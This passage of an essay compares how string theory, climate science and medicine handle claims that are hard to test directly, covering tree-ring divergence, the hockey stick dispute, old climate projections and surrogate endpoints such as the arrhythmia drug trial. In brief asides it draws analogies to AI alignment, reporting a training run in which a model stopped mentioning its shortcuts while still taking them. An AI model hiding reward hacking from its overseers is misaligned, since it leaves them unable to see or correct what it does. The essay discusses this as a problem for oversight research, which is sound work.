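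Daniele Oriti, who also works on quantum gravity, goes further in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017). He argues that a community never literally comes up with only one idea. Researchers have several, and they set most of them aside as too undeveloped or as lacking some feature they want. Someone who insists that a theory of quantum gravity must unify all the forces, for instance, has already excluded theories that describe only gravity. "No alternatives" therefore summarizes judgements the field has already made, so treating it as new evidence counts those judgements twice.

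Oriti also worries that physicists who accept the argument will see no serious rivals and so will not spend years developing one. He cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who found that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence, and that later scientists found others that fit it equally well. Oriti recommends developing as many competing theories as possible, especially when experiments are scarce.

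In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid argues that his view is a reason to pursue alternatives. The table supports this, since failing to find rivals leaves the theory's probability at 84% after a good search and 42% after a poor one. A field that wants to use the argument should therefore pay people to look for rivals. Oriti's worry remains, because the people most convinced by the argument have the least reason to look.

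Dawid gives a better reply in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the magazine Inference. In the late 1990s two groups of astronomers measured distant supernovae and inferred that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The measurements were clear, but physicists took years to agree that nothing else explained them. They had to infer from the absence of a convincing alternative that none existed. Dawid says that if this inference is acceptable there, nobody can rule it out in principle for string theory. That seems right, but the astronomers could also collect new data that made the alternatives less likely, whereas string theorists mostly have to rely on searching for alternatives and not finding any.

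### Proving that there are no rivals

Some recent results about scattering amplitudes do not depend on how well anyone searched. Scattering amplitudes are the formulas physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to collide and fly apart in a given way. The Veneziano amplitude describes the simplest collisions of open strings, which have loose ends. The Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude does the same for closed loops, whose vibrations include the carrier of gravity. Physicists have been trying to find out whether any other formula obeys general principles such as relativity and the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

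*Strings from Almost Nothing* (Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, 2025) showed that these principles force certain parts of an amplitude to be zero at particular values of the momentum that the particles exchange. It then assumed that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy when the exchanged momentum is held fixed, and that it has no zeros of this kind except the required ones. Only the two string amplitudes satisfy both assumptions. The paper calls the assumption about zeros its least conservative and says that extra zeros would not be inconsistent.

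*Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) reached the open-string formula by a different route but still needed a small ingredient from string theory. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) derived that ingredient in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*. They assumed maximal supersymmetry, the largest possible amount of a symmetry that pairs each particle with a partner of a different type, along with some further conditions. For gravity, these assumptions also allowed a formula with infinitely many kinds of particle at a single mass, which they needed an extra assumption to exclude. *A Dispersive Bootstrap for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2026) likewise needed two further assumptions to reach the exact closed-string values.

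In the worked example, a uniqueness proof would raise the probability that a theory has no rivals to 100%, but only among theories that meet the proof's assumptions. We don't yet know whether nature meets them, and experiments have not found any supersymmetry, let alone the maximal kind. The proofs also cover only the simplest approximation to a collision.

They do improve on the claim that Rovelli attacked, because anyone can check the listed assumptions for a weak one. According to Cheung and colleagues, an earlier argument for uniqueness relied on a conjecture about where amplitudes vanish, and later work found that the conjecture often fails. So string theorists get feedback on what follows from their assumptions, but very little on whether the assumptions are true.

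### Working on a theory and believing it

Cabrera thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing reasons to pursue a theory with reasons to believe it. A physicist can work on both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two are inconsistent in their present forms and it would be irrational to believe both. People can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false. The lack of experimental evidence is therefore a good reason not to believe string theory yet, but it isn't enough to show that physicists should stop working on it.

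There can be good reasons to pursue a theory that is probably false. If string theory had a 10% chance of being right and every rival had a 2% chance, it could be the best theory to work on and still have a 90% chance of being wrong. Lakatos's tolerance for scientists who stay with a degenerating programme also concerned whether to pursue a theory, rather than whether to believe it.

Dawid disputes the idea that the only question is which theory to pursue. He argues that purely strategic reasons can settle what to work on only if the candidates are about equally promising, and that someone has to judge whether they are. He adds that physicists do this research to learn about the world, so the probability that a theory is right matters to them for its own sake. Some string theorists have also made claims about whether the theory is true. Rovelli cites Joseph Polchinski, who put the probability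 that string theory is correct at 98.5%, well above the 84% in the most favourable row of the table.

That confidence is less common now. Dawid writes in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that string theorists were too optimistic in the 1990s about completing the theory, and that today they more often defend it as worth pursuing. He maintains that the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

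### The Higgs boson and the missing superpartners

In his letter to Inference, Dawid says that experience can test his method. Trust in the method should rise when experiments confirm a theory that physicists already trusted on non-empirical grounds, and fall when experiments refute one.

Dawid's best example of success is the Higgs boson, which most physicists had expected before its discovery at the LHC in 2012. He explains in Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology* that the Standard Model could not account for the masses of elementary particles without it, and that no other satisfactory explanation was in sight. The claim physicists trusted was fairly broad. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger note that it allowed for one Higgs particle or several, either elementary or made of smaller parts.

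Supersymmetry is the main failure. Many theorists expected the LHC to produce superpartners, the heavier partners that supersymmetry assigns to the known particles. Quantum effects should make the Higgs boson enormously heavy, but superpartners would cancel most of this effect if they were not much heavier than about 1 TeV, roughly a thousand times the mass of a proton. The LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have found none. Under common simplifying assumptions, their searches rule out gluinos, the partners of the particles that bind quarks together, up to masses of about 2 TeV.

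Rovelli says the LHC's failure to find superpartners should dramatically lower confidence in string theory. He is right that confidence should fall if finding them would have raised it, but the size of the drop depends on how strongly the theory predicted them. Suppose a physicist gave string theory even odds, and thought the LHC had a 50% chance of finding superpartners if the theory was right and a 25% chance if it was wrong. Finding none multiplies the odds by 50/75, which lowers the theory's probability from 50% to 40%. If the physicist had instead put those chances at 95% and 50%, the probability would have fallen to 9%. String theory does not fix the energy at which superpartners appear, so the smaller drop is easier to defend.

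The result is worse for the argument from past success, as Nowry (2024) suggests in a master's thesis at York University in Canada. A large community trusted an untested idea, mainly on theoretical grounds, and the particles didn't appear. Theorists knew of other ways to explain a light Higgs boson, so one could argue that superpartners at LHC energies never had a proper no-alternatives argument behind them and shouldn't count against the method. That may be true, but anyone who decides which theories count after seeing the results can give the method whatever record they like. Oriti therefore asks for a success rate that includes the failures, based on a detailed and broad study of history. Nowry also argues that Henri Poincaré's theory of the ether, which predates relativity, would have passed Dawid's tests as well as string theory does.

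The past-success argument may also be redundant. Any successor to the Standard Model has to reproduce its correct predictions, and physicists already give the successor credit for that. If the argument adds nothing more, Dawid loses his main reason for thinking that physicists have failed to find rival theories because few exist rather than because the problem is hard.

Consistency also gave stronger support to the Higgs boson than to the superpartners. Without a Higgs boson or some substitute, the Standard Model gives probabilities above 100% for certain collisions at energies around 1 TeV, so something new had to appear at energies the LHC could reach. A light Higgs boson without superpartners is consistent, but it requires some very large numbers to cancel almost exactly, which theorists found hard to believe.

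Consistency was a good guide for physicists when they were extending a theory that experiments had already confirmed at nearby energies, and when the alternative was a contradiction rather than an unlikely coincidence. The top quark and the Higgs boson both met these conditions, and physicists could eventually check the answers with accelerators. String theorists also start from a real conflict, between quantum theory and gravity, but that conflict becomes unavoidable only near the Planck energy, about 10^15 times higher than the energies at which anyone has tested the theories they are extending.

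## Climate science: proxies for past temperatures and old projections checked later

Climate scientists have widespread thermometer readings for only about the last 150 years. They use proxies to estimate earlier temperatures and models to project future ones. They have been able to check some of their estimates and projections against measured temperatures, but string theorists have not been able to check their work against measurements in this way.

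### Reading a temperature from a tree

Climate scientists start with a physical reason why a proxy should respond to temperature. Near the northern or upper edge of a forest, cold limits how much trees grow, so they form denser wood in warm summers. Corals add a band each year, and its chemistry depends on the temperature and composition of the water. In polar ice, the proportion of heavy oxygen atoms in each layer depends partly on how cold the clouds were when the snow formed. Factors other than temperature affect all of these proxies. Trees also respond to drought, for example, and the oxygen in tropical ice depends on rainfall in the lowlands nearby.

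Researchers then date the layers, which they can do to the exact year for tree rings. They also correct for the age of the trees, because trees grow differently as they get older, but this correction can also remove slow climate changes from the record.

Next comes calibration. Researchers take the years for which they have both rings and thermometer readings, and fit a line:

temperature = a + b × ring density

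They use the same line to turn older rings into temperatures. The US National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) lists the two assumptions behind this step: the relationship is a straight line, and it was the same in earlier centuries as in the calibration years. The second assumption, called stationarity, is harder to check. Alignment researchers make a similar assumption when they test a warning sign on today's models and expect it to work on stronger ones.

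Calibration also tends to make past climates look too steady. Ring density is partly noise, so the best estimate for a given year is usually closer to the average than the true temperature was. Eduardo Zorita and Hans von Storch showed this with a simulated climate, where they knew every temperature. They made artificial proxies by adding noise to those temperatures, and the more noise they added, the smaller the reconstructed swings became. Other researchers have designed methods that preserve slow changes better. According to the National Research Council, their results suggest that temperature swings over the last 1,000 to 2,000 years may have been about twice as large as earlier reconstructions showed.

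### Scoring a reconstruction on withheld years

For validation, researchers keep some thermometer years out of the calibration and see how well the proxy predicts them. A common measure is the reduction-of-error score, or RE:

RE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared error of guessing the calibration average every year)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. One that does no better than the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose the calibration years averaged 10.0°C and researchers withheld four later years:

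| Year | Thermometer | Reconstruction | Squared error of the reconstruction | Squared error of guessing 10.0°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4°C | 10.6°C | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 10.8°C | 10.6°C | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10.6°C | 10.8°C | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 11.0°C | 10.8°C | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 0.16 | 2.16 |

The RE is 1 − 0.16/2.16, or about 0.93. This is a high score, but guessing 10.7°C every year, the average of the four withheld years, would score 0.91. Nearly all of the score comes from matching the rise between the two periods. The coefficient of efficiency (CE) is stricter because it uses that guess as its baseline. The guess's squared errors add up to 0.20, so the CE is 1 − 0.16/0.20, or only 0.20.

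The difference matters because many things increased during the twentieth century. Rising carbon dioxide may have fertilised some trees, and those trees could have a high RE even if they barely responded to temperature. Correlation can mislead even more. The National Research Council gives an example of a reconstruction that correlates perfectly with the true temperatures but has a CE of −18.9, because its values are far off even though they rise and fall at the right times.

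### Checking one proxy against another

Researchers can test reconstructions against withheld thermometer readings only for the years when thermometers were in use. For earlier centuries, they compare proxies that should have different sources of error. Heat from the surface spreads slowly down into rock, so the temperatures in a deep borehole hold a blurred record of the last few centuries. Mountain glaciers shorten when the climate warms, and old paintings show where some of them ended. From about 1600 onwards, both kinds of evidence agree with the large reconstructions based on tree rings and other proxies, and it is hard to think of an error that would affect trees, rock and glaciers in the same way.

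There is less evidence for temperatures before 1600, and different research groups often use the same few records, so their agreement counts for less than it would if their records were independent.

*The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* (Büntgen, Allen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a reconstruction depends on the researchers' choices. Fifteen groups worked independently from the same ring widths, taken from nine regions, to produce their best reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures over the past 2,000 years. Their estimates for the summer of 536, which followed a large volcanic eruption, ranged from 0.4°C to 3.4°C below the 1961–1990 average. Nine of the fifteen placed the warmest summer of the period between 1994 and 2016. The average of all fifteen reconstructions had an RE of 0.44 to 0.74 and a CE of 0.23 to 0.45, depending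 on which years were withheld for testing.

All fifteen reconstructions did show cooling after the 24 largest eruptions of the period. Eruptions leave sulphate in polar ice, so researchers can date them without using ring widths, which makes this a useful check for centuries without thermometers. But the cooling lasts only a few years, so the check is little help in judging whether trees record slow changes correctly.

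### Trees that stopped following the thermometer

In 1995 Gordon Jacoby and Rosanne D'Arrigo reported that white spruces in Alaska followed temperature less closely than they used to. Three years later Keith Briffa and colleagues found a similar pattern across the far north, using data from more than 300 sites. Temperatures had risen since about 1960, but wood density had not kept up. Researchers call this the divergence problem.

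*On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) updated the Alaskan comparison using year-to-year changes. The correlation between growth and early-summer temperature fell from 0.62 in 1910–1969 to 0.31 in 1970–2002. Growth also became more closely related to rainfall, which suggests that hotter summers were leaving the trees short of water.

Drought does not explain the divergence at every site. In Siberia, heavier winter snow may have delayed the start of the growing season. Air pollution reduced the sunlight reaching the ground, and ozone loss may have exposed trees to more ultraviolet radiation. Researchers may have compared some trees with the wrong temperature measure, since growth may depend on daytime highs, which in some regions rose more slowly than night-time lows. Some of the divergence may come from the correction for tree age, which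 can distort the most recent years of a series. D'Arrigo and colleagues found no consistent pattern and doubted that there was a single cause.

One proposed cause of the divergence is that trees grow less when summers get too hot. This would be especially bad for reconstructions, because a narrow ring could mean either a cold summer or a very hot one. At a site in the Yukon, tree growth seemed to peak when July averaged 12.4°C and to decline in hotter summers. But the result depended heavily on how researchers had corrected the local weather station's record, and with another correction the divergence was much weaker.

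Researchers could notice the divergence only because they had thermometer readings for the same decades, and they have none for the Middle Ages. If trees also stopped responding to warmth during a warm medieval century, a reconstruction would show that century as cooler than it was, and modern warming would look more exceptional than it is.

Edward Cook and colleagues provide the best evidence that northern trees did not stop tracking temperature in earlier warm periods. They compared eight northern sites with six further south, where divergence is weaker. The two groups roughly agreed from the Middle Ages until about 1950, and then separated. If the northern trees had stopped tracking temperature in an earlier warm period, the groups should have separated then too. This is a good test, but it used only fourteen records, the medieval part is the least certain, and it would miss a failure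 that affected both groups.

Many researchers responded by leaving recent decades out of the calibration, because a line fitted to the divergent years would make past centuries look too warm. But this also removes the hottest years from the test, and those years would best show how trees behave in a warm climate. Rob Wilson and colleagues instead built a reconstruction only from series that still matched their local thermometers. It showed warming of 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2000, while the thermometers showed 0.32°C. The gap disappeared when they compared the reconstruction with summer daytime highs. But when series are chosen because they match the thermometers, the match can no longer serve as an independent test.

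Newer work suggests that methods caused a good part of the problem. In Büntgen and colleagues' experiment, three of the fifteen reconstructions were about 0.4°C too cold for the 1990s. Three others followed the warming very well, although one of them had included thermometer data. Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree‐Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, sampled nine sites from Utah and Colorado to the Arctic. With the methods of 1998, the gap between tree-ring and thermometer temperatures exceeded 1°C by 2020. The gap shrank, and at some sites vanished, when they used more trees of mixed ages, a better correction for age, and the months that mattered most for growth at each site.

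They chose those months by how well growth followed temperature from year to year, not by whether the long-term trends matched, so they were not picking the months that gave the answer they wanted. They matched tree growth to thermometer records over 1893–1950, then measured the gap between the two in later years.

In northern Scandinavia, researchers now attribute an early case of divergence to the methods used, according to *Beyond maximum density*, and newer reconstructions there reproduce the recent warming. But some of the divergence is real. At Kunz and colleagues' southern sites, tree growth stopped following year-to-year changes in temperature in the second half of the twentieth century and depends increasingly on water. *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* reports the first signs of divergence in high-elevation Swiss larches, beginning in 2010. A proxy can therefore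 pass validation for decades and then fail at a particular site, so researchers have to keep checking it.

### The "hockey stick" dispute

In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many kinds of proxy into a temperature history of the Northern Hemisphere for the previous 600 years. A year later they extended it to 1,000 years. Their graph showed a long, slight decline followed by a steep twentieth-century rise, and became known as the "hockey stick" because of its shape. They concluded that the late twentieth century was warmer than any other time in the millennium.

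Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick criticized the statistics, the choice of trees and the validation scores. Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the evidence, and the council's committee reported in 2006.

The best-known criticism concerned principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many series in a few. Mann's team had measured each series against its average during the calibration period, rather than its average over the whole record. This gives extra weight to any series whose recent values differ from its earlier ones. To test the criticism, the committee generated sets of 50 random series with no common signal, each 600 steps long, and measured each series against the average of its last 100 steps. The leading summary series of each set still had a hockey-stick shape.

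The method could produce the pattern from data that didn't contain it, and the National Research Council recommended against using it. But other teams had made reconstructions without principal components, and their curves were similar to the original. It took both a test of the method and a comparison with other reconstructions to show that the method was faulty but the fault had little effect on the result.

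The committee gave more weight to another criticism, that for years before the sixteenth century the 1999 reconstruction depended strongly on trees from one region, the Great Basin in the western United States. The validation was also weak, because the committee calculated that the 45 withheld years contained only about nine independent pieces of information about changes lasting a decade or longer. A later reconstruction by Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, using the same procedure and proxies, had CE values between 0.10 and −0.22, depending on how far back it went. The committee considered RE, the statistic Mann's team had used, to be a minimum requirement, and found that published reconstructions had generally understated their uncertainty.

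Instead of accepting or rejecting the whole graph, the National Research Council gave each claim its own level of confidence:

| Claim | The committee's confidence in 2006 |
|---|---|
| The late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years | High |
| Large-scale temperatures between 900 and 1600 | Lower |
| The late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the last 1,000 years | "Plausible" |
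| The 1990s were the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in 1,000 years | Lower still |
| Average temperatures before about 900 | Very little |

It added that reconstructions are not the primary evidence that people are warming the climate.

Later work made the main conclusion much stronger. The PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group of researchers who study past climates, published a database of 692 records from trees, corals, ice, sediments and other sources. In 2019 it applied seven statistical methods to records from the database and found that warming over periods of 20 years or more was fastest in the second half of the twentieth century. A companion study found that the warmest period of the last 2,000 years fell in the twentieth century for more than 98% of the globe. Both studies addressed the committee's complaints about relying on a few trees and a single method, although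 the thermometer record was still short.

### Seventeen old projections

Climate projections are easier to check than reconstructions once enough time has passed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed each one's publication, up to 2017 or the year the projection ended. The projections came from three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and from a search for old papers that had projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on.

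For ten of the 17 projections, the difference between projected and observed warming was within the uncertainty. Four other projections had too much warming and three had too little.

A projection can miss because the model is wrong or because its inputs are. Physics determines how much the Earth warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas, but people decide how much gas to emit, and climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee that. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They converted the result into the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

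implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The most famous projection to do better on this measure was the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because its levels of methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, were too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model warmed roughly 21% too much for its forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

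The correction also exposed projections that had succeeded by luck. Hausfather and colleagues gave every projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 for one that does worse than assuming no change:

| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
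| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Mitchell's projection had the second-highest score on temperature alone. But it left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made it too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too small. These errors cancelled, but anyone who trusted the model because of its record would have been misled once they stopped cancelling. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls even Sawyer's success "somewhat fortuitous".

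A correction like this could be used to excuse almost any failed forecast, since nearly all of them had some wrong input. That risk is smaller here because the modellers had published their inputs along with their results, so nobody could invent them later, and because Hausfather and colleagues applied the same correction to every projection, including those it made look worse. But they chose the scoring method after the temperatures were known. Earthquake forecasters now set the scoring rules in advance.

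Some of the improvement from 10 matches to 14 may come from the added uncertainty about the real forcing, which makes it easier for a projection to count as a match. The correction changed individual skill scores a great deal, but the average was 0.69 on both measures. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model. His low scenario failed the corrected test while the other two passed, although all three used the same physics. Forcing in that scenario stayed roughly constant after 2000, and the method works poorly when projected forcing differs so much from the real forcing.

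### Could the models have been tuned?

Critics object that modellers adjust their models until they reproduce the past, and Hausfather and colleagues partly agree. Models cannot calculate small-scale processes directly, so modellers represent them with adjustable numbers, which they do not always choose independently of the temperature record. A good match to twentieth-century temperatures may therefore be a result of calibration rather than evidence that the model is accurate.

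But nobody can tune a model to temperatures that have not happened yet. Most projections from the early 1970s also used very simple models, whose only inputs were a path for carbon dioxide and an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to it. Scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a model tuned to recent trends would probably have wrongly projected further cooling. The early projections that succeeded therefore passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. By 1995 the warming was visible and extending the trend would have been a reasonable guess, so later successes are weaker evidence.

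Too little time has passed to test the modern models that governments rely on in the same way. RealClimate argues that the older models' successes should still increase confidence in them. That is reasonable for average global temperature, because the new models build on the same basic physics. The argument is much weaker for rainfall or regional climate, which Hausfather and colleagues did not score.

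Sea level provides a separate test. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared the IPCC's projections from the mid-1990s with satellite measurements and found them remarkably accurate, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. heise online's *Climate change* reports that the IPCC had projected a rise of 8 cm and the satellites measured 9 cm. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so its estimate for everything else must have been about 1 cm too high. As with Mitchell's projection, the total was more accurate than its components. The ice-sheet error is more worrying, because the ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by many metres.

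Regional sea-level projections have also done fairly well. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered out natural fluctuations and found that observations fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, so global figures can be accurate even when regional ones are not.

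### What made the checks possible

Researchers could check reconstructions because trees and thermometers recorded the same years. If people had stopped measuring temperature in 1960, researchers would not have seen the divergence and would probably have kept trusting the northern trees. Google also had a second measure in the small training run it reported in October 2026. The model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts, but its solutions still showed signs of them. Alignment researchers don't yet have a second measure for systems that could defeat their overseers, though they can create one for weaker models by planting flaws.

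The old projections were published with numbers, dates and assumptions, so researchers could later score them. A prediction that "the climate will warm" would have proved correct whether the physics behind it was good or bad. An alignment team could be equally specific by predicting how often a model will cheat after a given amount and kind of training. If the prediction failed, others could check whether the team had misunderstood the model or the developer had trained it differently from what the team assumed.

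## Medicine: substitute measures for slow outcomes, and trial registration

Medical researchers can run experiments that climate scientists cannot. In a randomised trial, they assign patients by chance to a treatment group or a comparison group and see which group does better. But the outcome that matters most may take many years to observe. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, estimate that in one common type of early breast cancer, about 13 years pass before a fifth of the treated patients have died.

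Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, an early marker that they expect to predict how patients will feel, function or survive. For example, they measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. This makes trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

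Doctors give drugs to change a surrogate, much as AI developers may train a model to do well on a safety benchmark, whereas climate scientists only use tree rings to estimate past temperatures. A drug can change the surrogate without changing the underlying disease. It can also cause harm in another way, so that the surrogate improves while patients get worse.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

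Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra, early heartbeats. Frequent extra beats are associated with a roughly fourfold higher death rate. In the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed these beats very well. Regulators had approved them for serious arrhythmias, but doctors also gave them to patients with few or no symptoms because they believed that suppressing the extra beats would reduce sudden deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

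No trial had shown that the drugs saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) first ran a pilot study with about 500 patients, which confirmed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but was too small to measure their effect on deaths. In June 1987 it began enrolling patients in the full trial, which also included a third drug, moricizine. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators wanted 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths over three years.

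Doctors first tried one or more of the drugs on each patient, looking for one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Patients who did not respond to the drugs or could not tolerate them left the study. The investigators randomly assigned the rest to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to an identical placebo. The trial therefore tested the surrogate under the conditions most favorable to it, because it compared only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed.

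The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. Before enrolment began, an independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a matching statistical boundary for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

In September 1988 the board saw the first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were only about 5% of the deaths the investigators expected, so the board chose not to find out which group was which. The gap then widened. In March 1989 the board learned that the patients on the drugs were the ones dying, and asked staff to check the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. When it met again in April, the difference between drugs and placebo had crossed the boundary for harm. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives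 the figures for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | On the drugs (730 patients) | On placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The board recommended stopping both drugs, although only about 15% of the expected events had occurred.

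The board could easily have stopped the trial too early. The September count of 3 deaths against 19 would have crossed the boundary, but it left out deaths that clinics had not yet reported. The true count at that date, 10 against 22, would not have crossed it. DeMets and Friedman say the board also had to consider whether the evidence would persuade doctors, because many more patients would have remained at risk if doctors had not changed their practice.

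The trial also could not show whether the drugs had killed some patients before the comparison started, because everyone took them during the opening phase. When the investigators continued with moricizine alone, they gave half the new patients a placebo for the first two weeks. There were 17 sudden deaths on moricizine in that period and 3 on placebo, and the board ended that part of the trial in 1991 as well.

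A surrogate can even look better because patients are dying. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died by the sixth week, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose heartbeats researchers could still record, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. That count excluded any patients who had died of an arrhythmia, but the trial's investigators called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic agent.

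Heart failure drugs produced similar surprises. Milrinone improves heart function and the ability to exercise, but DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) report that in a large trial, 29.9% of patients on the drug died, compared with 24.1% on placebo. In a small trial of vesnarinone, even deaths were lower, at 13 on the drug and 33 on placebo, but in the larger trial that followed, 22.9% of patients on the same dose died, compared with 18.9% on placebo.

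### Why correlation is not enough

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in 1989. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
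4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The fourth condition means that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome:

risk of death, given surrogate and treatment = risk of death, given surrogate alone

If a surrogate captures a drug's whole effect, knowing which of two patients with the same surrogate value took the drug should not change the estimate of either patient's chances. In practice, researchers often accept that a treatment has no remaining effect if the effect is not statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate, but a trial may be too small to detect a real effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the adjustment can also mislead because researchers randomise the treatment but not the surrogate.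 Something else about the patients may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

The first condition is also awkward, because it requires a trial of the slow outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers can therefore validate a surrogate only on older treatments, and must then assume it will work for a new one.

Buyse and colleagues explain how a surrogate measure can predict which patients will live and still fail to predict which treatments will help them. People with milder disease tend to do better on both the surrogate and survival, which creates a correlation even if changing the surrogate has no effect on survival. A treatment may also have toxic effects that the surrogate does not reflect. And if doctors treat patients with poor surrogate results more aggressively, those patients may catch up, so that a better drug shows no advantage in survival.

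### Comparing treatment effects across trials

A more direct check uses many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Researchers plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other. They calculate R², the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. R² is 1 if a straight line through the points predicts the effects on the outcome perfectly, and 0 if it predicts none of their variation.

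Suppose four trials each compare a new cancer drug with standard care, with 100 patients in each group. The surrogate is whether the tumour disappears, and the true outcome is survival for five years. For simplicity, standard care gives the same results every time:

| Treatment | Survivors among patients whose tumour disappeared | Survivors among the rest | All survivors | Extra tumours cleared | Extra survivors |
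|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 | | |
| Drug A | 53 of 60 | 11 of 40 | 64 | 10 | 4 |
| Drug B | 51 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 56 | 20 | −4 |
| Drug C | 54 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 56 | 30 | −4 |
| Drug D | 63 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 64 | 40 | 4 |

In every row, patients whose tumour disappeared were at least three times as likely to survive as those whose tumour did not. Under standard care the difference in survival is 60 percentage points, so someone who trusted the correlation would expect drug C, which clears 30 extra tumours, to save 18 extra patients, but four more die. The R² across the four trials is exactly 0. This could happen if disappearing tumours were mainly a sign of mild disease. The drugs would then clear tumours in sicker patients without changing their prospects, and the small differences in survival would come from other effects of the drugs.

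Real breast cancer trials gave almost the same result. Some patients who take drugs before surgery have no cancer left in the tissue that surgeons remove. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients had less than half the rate of recurrence, death and similar events that other patients had (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Critics objected that 12 trials are few, and that they mixed different treatments and types of breast cancer. These are good reasons to doubt that the true R² is so low, but they aren't evidence that it is high. Some critics argued that the patient-level correlation is sufficient by itself, but Buyse and colleagues reject this.

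Researchers don't always apply the trial-level test before they endorse a surrogate. Progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, is a common surrogate in cancer trials. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* examined 47 studies that had declared it valid. Only 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 included no quantitative argument.

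### Surrogates that held up

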